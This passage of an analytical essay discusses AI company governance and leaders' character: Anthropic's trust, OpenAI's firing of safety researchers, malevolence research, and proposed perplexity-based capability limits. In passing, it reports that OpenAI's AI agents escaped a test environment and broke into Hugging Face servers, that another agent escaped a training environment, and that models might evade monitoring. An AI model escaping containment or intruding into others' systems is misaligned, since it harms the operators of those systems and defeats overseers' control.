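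The Trust has not yet had a public test comparable to OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023. When loops wrote, the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were still unpublished, so outsiders could not check how easily stockholders could end the Trust or whether it had promised to choose directors in a particular way.

### Dropped commitments and changed minds

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, published a critique that called Anthropic untrustworthy. He alleged, though not under oath, that its leaders had misled people and that the company had dropped explicit commitments. He asked employees to consider stopping work on more capable AI or pressing for stronger governance.

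Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Samin had evidence of "various shady things" that was worth collecting, but thought he had presented it uncharitably. Ngo argued that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, so a gap between what they said and what they later did does not necessarily mean they were deceiving anyone. He wanted Samin to name a standard and say how Anthropic compared with other AI companies. He also thought outsiders underestimate how easily a broadly trustworthy leader with too much to do can neglect some things.

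Samin asked Ngo for specific examples of unfairness. One example he gave was the claim that Anthropic was as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Both companies sell products, but Ngo said that a fair comparison would also look at how they divide their staff, computing power and executives' time.

Ngo's point about changed minds is a good answer to the charge of deception, which requires evidence of what the leaders believed when they spoke, but a weaker answer to the charge of untrustworthiness. Others can rely on a trustworthy person's promises even when they can't check them, and an employee who joined because of a promise that was later broken has lost something even if the promise was sincere. Another participant in the debate similarly said that what matters is whether the company will keep its commitments once it has an incentive to break them.

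A company can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would make it change a commitment, or by giving someone else the power to block the change. In its original account of the Trust, Anthropic mentions that the Trust receives notice of major actions and chooses directors, but doesn't mention a veto over changes to the company's safety promises.

### The safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

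Directors and trustees can act only on what they know, and in 2023 OpenAI's board learned much of it from Murati and Sutskever. A company's self-governance therefore depends partly on how it treats employees who raise concerns. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, saying they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

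The dispute partly concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had done it. Balesni had been working with people at other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

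OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that its work required a high degree of trust, but did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

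Neither side was speaking under oath, and both could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. METR should know what Korbak told it, and the oversight groups that received the letter could ask to see OpenAI's investigation. If they saw only the executives' summary, they would be relying on the executives' account, much as the directors did in 2023.

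## Whether leaders' character is a catastrophic-risk factor

If boards and trusts cannot reliably restrain a chief executive, more depends on the chief executive's character. Some people who study AI therefore treat the character of a few company leaders as a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse. Others think it hardly matters who runs these companies, because competitors and investors would push anyone in the job the same way.

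### Dishonesty, recklessness, love of power and malevolence

Dishonesty, recklessness, love of power and malevolence are different faults, and a person can have one without the others. A dishonest leader misleads people, and a reckless one takes great risks with their lives. A leader who loves power tries to get control and keep it, perhaps for a cause they sincerely believe in. Malevolence, a tendency to disvalue or fail to value other people's well-being, is a stronger charge than dishonesty, because a leader who tells colleagues what they want to hear may still care about them.

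Most accusations against AI leaders are about honesty, including the former directors' complaint about Altman and Samin's critique of Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that Musk has called Altman a "liar" and a "swindler". Musk made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI in 2025, and Altman has suggested that Musk was just trying to slow down a competitor.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, said the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. He was not under oath, and he was complaining about a race among companies more than about any one person.

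Altman accused Musk of wanting too much power. He testified in May 2026 that Musk had insisted on majority control of any for-profit version of OpenAI and had offered only a vague promise that his share would shrink (Quartz, 2026). He also testified that when the other founders asked what would happen if Musk died while in control, Musk replied that control might pass to his children (Fortune). Altman was under oath, but he was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and had once competed with Musk to be OpenAI's chief executive.

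None of these charges amounts to malevolence, which is the subject of the best-known research on leaders' character and long-term risk.

### Malevolent leaders and long-term risk

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) takes Hitler, Mao and Stalin as its first examples and describes such people using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). People with these traits often want power and may be overrepresented among political and business leaders. In power, they could make war more likely or set up a permanent dictatorship. If they ran an advanced AI project, they might ignore warning signs and skip precautions.

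One objection is that extremist ideology and political instability caused the worst atrocities, whoever was in charge. Althaus and Baumann replied that leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew rose to power in rather autocratic systems and used that power comparatively well. A few chosen examples can't show how much of the difference was due to personality, and Althaus and Baumann admitted that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who caused disasters. They called the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risk factors "fairly weak".

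They were also most confident about autocracies. An ordinary chief executive can't imprison his critics, and he has to worry about courts and resignations. Their argument therefore applies to AI leaders only to the extent that advanced AI gives them power that these limits don't constrain.

### Judging a chief executive from outside

A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, gathers estimates of how common dark traits are. Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2 percent of the general population. In one study of more than 37,000 people, over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering too. People who answer such surveys may not be typical, and some may exaggerate. The essay treats these traits as a continuum on which almost everyone falls, and stresses that they can coexist with real moral convictions, as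 they did in Stalin, who repeatedly risked prison for communism.

This makes the traits hard to detect. Althaus and Baumann pointed out that most tests use interviews or questionnaires, which a clever malevolent person can beat by lying. They suggested asking peers and former associates instead. Reporters and lawyers have done something like that with Altman, but several of the people they asked now compete with him.

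Outsiders can conclude little about whether a leader is malevolent, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. If 2 percent of people were highly malevolent, and they were five times as likely as everyone else to habitually tell people contradictory things, someone with that habit would have about a 9 percent chance of being highly malevolent. That might justify closer supervision in a very powerful job, but anyone who called such people highly malevolent would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

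Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership, wrote IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023) in the week of Altman's firing. He compared AI leaders to people who control weapons of mass destruction, whom trained psychologists assess, and offered an illustrative fitness test. He questioned Altman's fitness because *The New Yorker* had quoted Altman telling the founders of one of his companies that he had guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. But preparing for a disaster isn't evidence of indifference to other people, and most people who have started a company would agree with the test's first item, "I am a risk-taker." A magazine reader also has only the anecdotes a journalist chose to print, whereas a military psychologist can interview the candidate.

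### The argument in four premises

The case for treating character as a risk factor doesn't require anyone to be malevolent. It needs four premises:

1. A few AI leaders will make irreversible decisions.
2. Outside checks on those decisions are weak.
3. Leaders differ in traits that affect how they decide.
4. Competition does not erase those differences.

One person rarely makes an irreversible decision at a large company. Hundreds of people train and test a model, and the company can usually withdraw it after release, though it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded and may be unable to switch off a system that has escaped its control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that AI could cause human extinction, doubt that even Altman has much freedom. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds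 It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that if he tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. But they also thought he could make things worse, which is enough for character to be a risk factor.

OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much a chief executive depends on other people, but they used that power to bring Altman back, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants him restrained. Altman has said that the board's legal power to fire him "didn't quite work" in practice, and called this a governance failure, according to California Insider. A law requiring outside approval before a company trained a dangerous model would be a much stronger check, if the regulator understood the technology.

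Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, argued that safety should never depend on having good people in charge. The public relies on rules, liability and independent oversight to keep food safe, and these still work when a responsible executive leaves or changes his mind. Such safeguards are worth building for AI, but many don't exist yet, and Freese agreed that character becomes "disturbingly relevant" when so few people have so much influence. Inspectors also need honest records. A leader who deceives inspectors, or lobbies against having them, weakens the safeguards that would make his character matter less.

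Leaders may also be too alike for the choice among them to matter, since anyone who reaches the top of an AI company is probably ambitious and comfortable with risk. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that top AI executives, as of 2025, did not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They made a partial exception, with low confidence, for Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, because they had seen him keep his word consistently. Their opinion is based on personal dealings, but it suggests that even severe critics see differences among leaders, and a small difference in caution can matter when the stakes are this high.

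Published portraits are a poor guide to how large these differences are. For example, *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) is one journalist's summary of how another, Kevin Roose, interprets these leaders in his book. It gives each man one motive: Amodei believes he must build dangerous AI before reckless people do, Altman wants to be biggest and fastest, and Hassabis is a scientist stuck in a race he didn't want.

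Simeon, a commenter on LessWrong, argued that until someone wins the race to AGI, a leader's willingness to give up power for something else, such as safety, matters more than what he ultimately wants for the world. At every stage of the race, a leader can gain power by giving up some safety. Most leaders will fund safety research that doesn't reduce their power, so their priorities show when the two conflict. Their ultimate goals matter mostly after one of them has beaten all his competitors, and Simeon thought even Altman's were mostly good, citing his work on fusion energy and basic income. Another commenter added that judgment matters too, including how well a leader responds to evidence, and Simeon agreed.

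Competition may leave leaders little room to give anything up. According to the structural explanation, competition, money and weak oversight determine what AI companies do more than personality does. In September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must slow down their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up, but Umoh noted that Amodei's proposed limits depended on the whole industry acting together. Altman also argued for slowing down, but both men's companies kept competing. Lovely (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that AI executives attack one another's motives while all racing to build the same machine, which nobody voted for.

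Still, a company with spare money or a lead over its rivals can use some of it to be more cautious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. If that is accurate, competition did not prevent the pause. Outsiders would need the company's computing records to know how much the pause set the company back.

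Leaders' reputations can also make the competition worse. Yudkowsky and Soares had heard of people who started AI companies because they feared what Hassabis would do if he developed advanced AI first, and VandeHei wrote that Amodei deeply distrusts Altman. Rivals who trusted one another would find it easier to slow down together. A leader with a reputation for breaking promises can therefore increase the danger even if he would have handled the technology well.

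Yudkowsky and Soares think leaders' character makes no difference to the final outcome. In their view, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods, however careful the company's leader was. If OpenAI shut down, they think another company or country would destroy the world instead. They therefore want a worldwide halt that doesn't need the companies' consent. Their conclusion about character follows only if a leader's care couldn't improve the odds of survival even slightly.

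### A worked example

Suppose, in an example where all the numbers are invented, that a leader has a 20 percent chance of facing an unchecked decision that could cause a catastrophe. A leader of better character makes a disastrous choice 10 percent of the time, and one of worse character 30 percent. The total risk is 2 percent under the better leader and 6 percent under the worse one, so character shifts it by 4 percentage points. A check that stops three in four bad choices cuts those risks to 0.5 and 1.5 percent, and the gap to 1 point. The worse leader with the check is safer than the better leader without it, which supports Freese.

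But a check works less well on a leader who deceives the people running it. If the worse leader misled his overseers so that they stopped only one in four of his bad choices, the risk under him would be 4.5 percent, and the gap would again be 4 points. A lack of candor could therefore raise catastrophic risk even without malevolence.

Rivals also shrink the gap. Without the check, if another company caused the same disaster half the time when the leader chose well, the risk would be 11 percent under the better leader and 13 percent under the worse one, a gap of only 2 percentage points. If a rival always caused the disaster, the gap would vanish, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

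### What the leaders say

Altman testified that he and his colleagues founded OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", Fortune reported. When a podcast interviewer asked whether he trusted himself with that kind of power, he gave what he called a standard response and said he wanted "a robust governance system", according to California Insider. OpenAI also says it doesn't want power to end up with a few companies, governments or individuals. Although outsiders can check who appoints OpenAI's directors, they can't check whether those directors would dare to fire Altman again.

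In November 2026 the argument turned to whether people should stay in control at all. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. She also cited Amodei's public remarks, including a February interview in which he said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, objected to a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

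Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

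His distinction fairly answers the accusation about free will, but some decisions fall on both sides of it. A system that decides which patients get a scarce treatment is both completing a task and governing people. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Castro observed that this view resembles Amodei's stated position. Anyone can read Altman's and Amodei's public statements, and researchers can test whether Claude, Anthropic's model, undermines human oversight, which Anthropic says it trains Claude not to do. It is much harder to establish what Anthropic's employees privately hope for, or what either chief executive would do if he could use a capable system to gain a large advantage.

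### Limits that outsiders could check

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). According to Constantin, they did not set a first limit, say who would check compliance or name a penalty.

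OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's perplexity figures, even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for doing this despite the real disadvantage to itself. By Simeon's standard, this counts modestly in the company's favor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in return on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed shared measures but objected that perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, a later stage when feedback teaches it to solve problems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same pretraining score, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's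 internal scale of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but was less capable overall, so a limit based on pretraining scores would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thought companies could, with little effort, make the score look worse without weakening the model. He thought limiting only pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaving AI. He proposed also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

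Other researchers have found support for two of these objections. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a limit would be good but less good than other proposals, partly because companies could game it. They pointed out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would do badly at predicting ordinary text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best such models. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which he said was far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

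A limit on measured ability would still be much easier to verify than a leader's intentions. An independent evaluator could run each company's models on the same secret text and test what the finished models can do. But the evaluator would need to know about every model a company had trained, including any it had not announced. Without access to the company's computing records, the evaluator would have to trust the chief executive to disclose them all.
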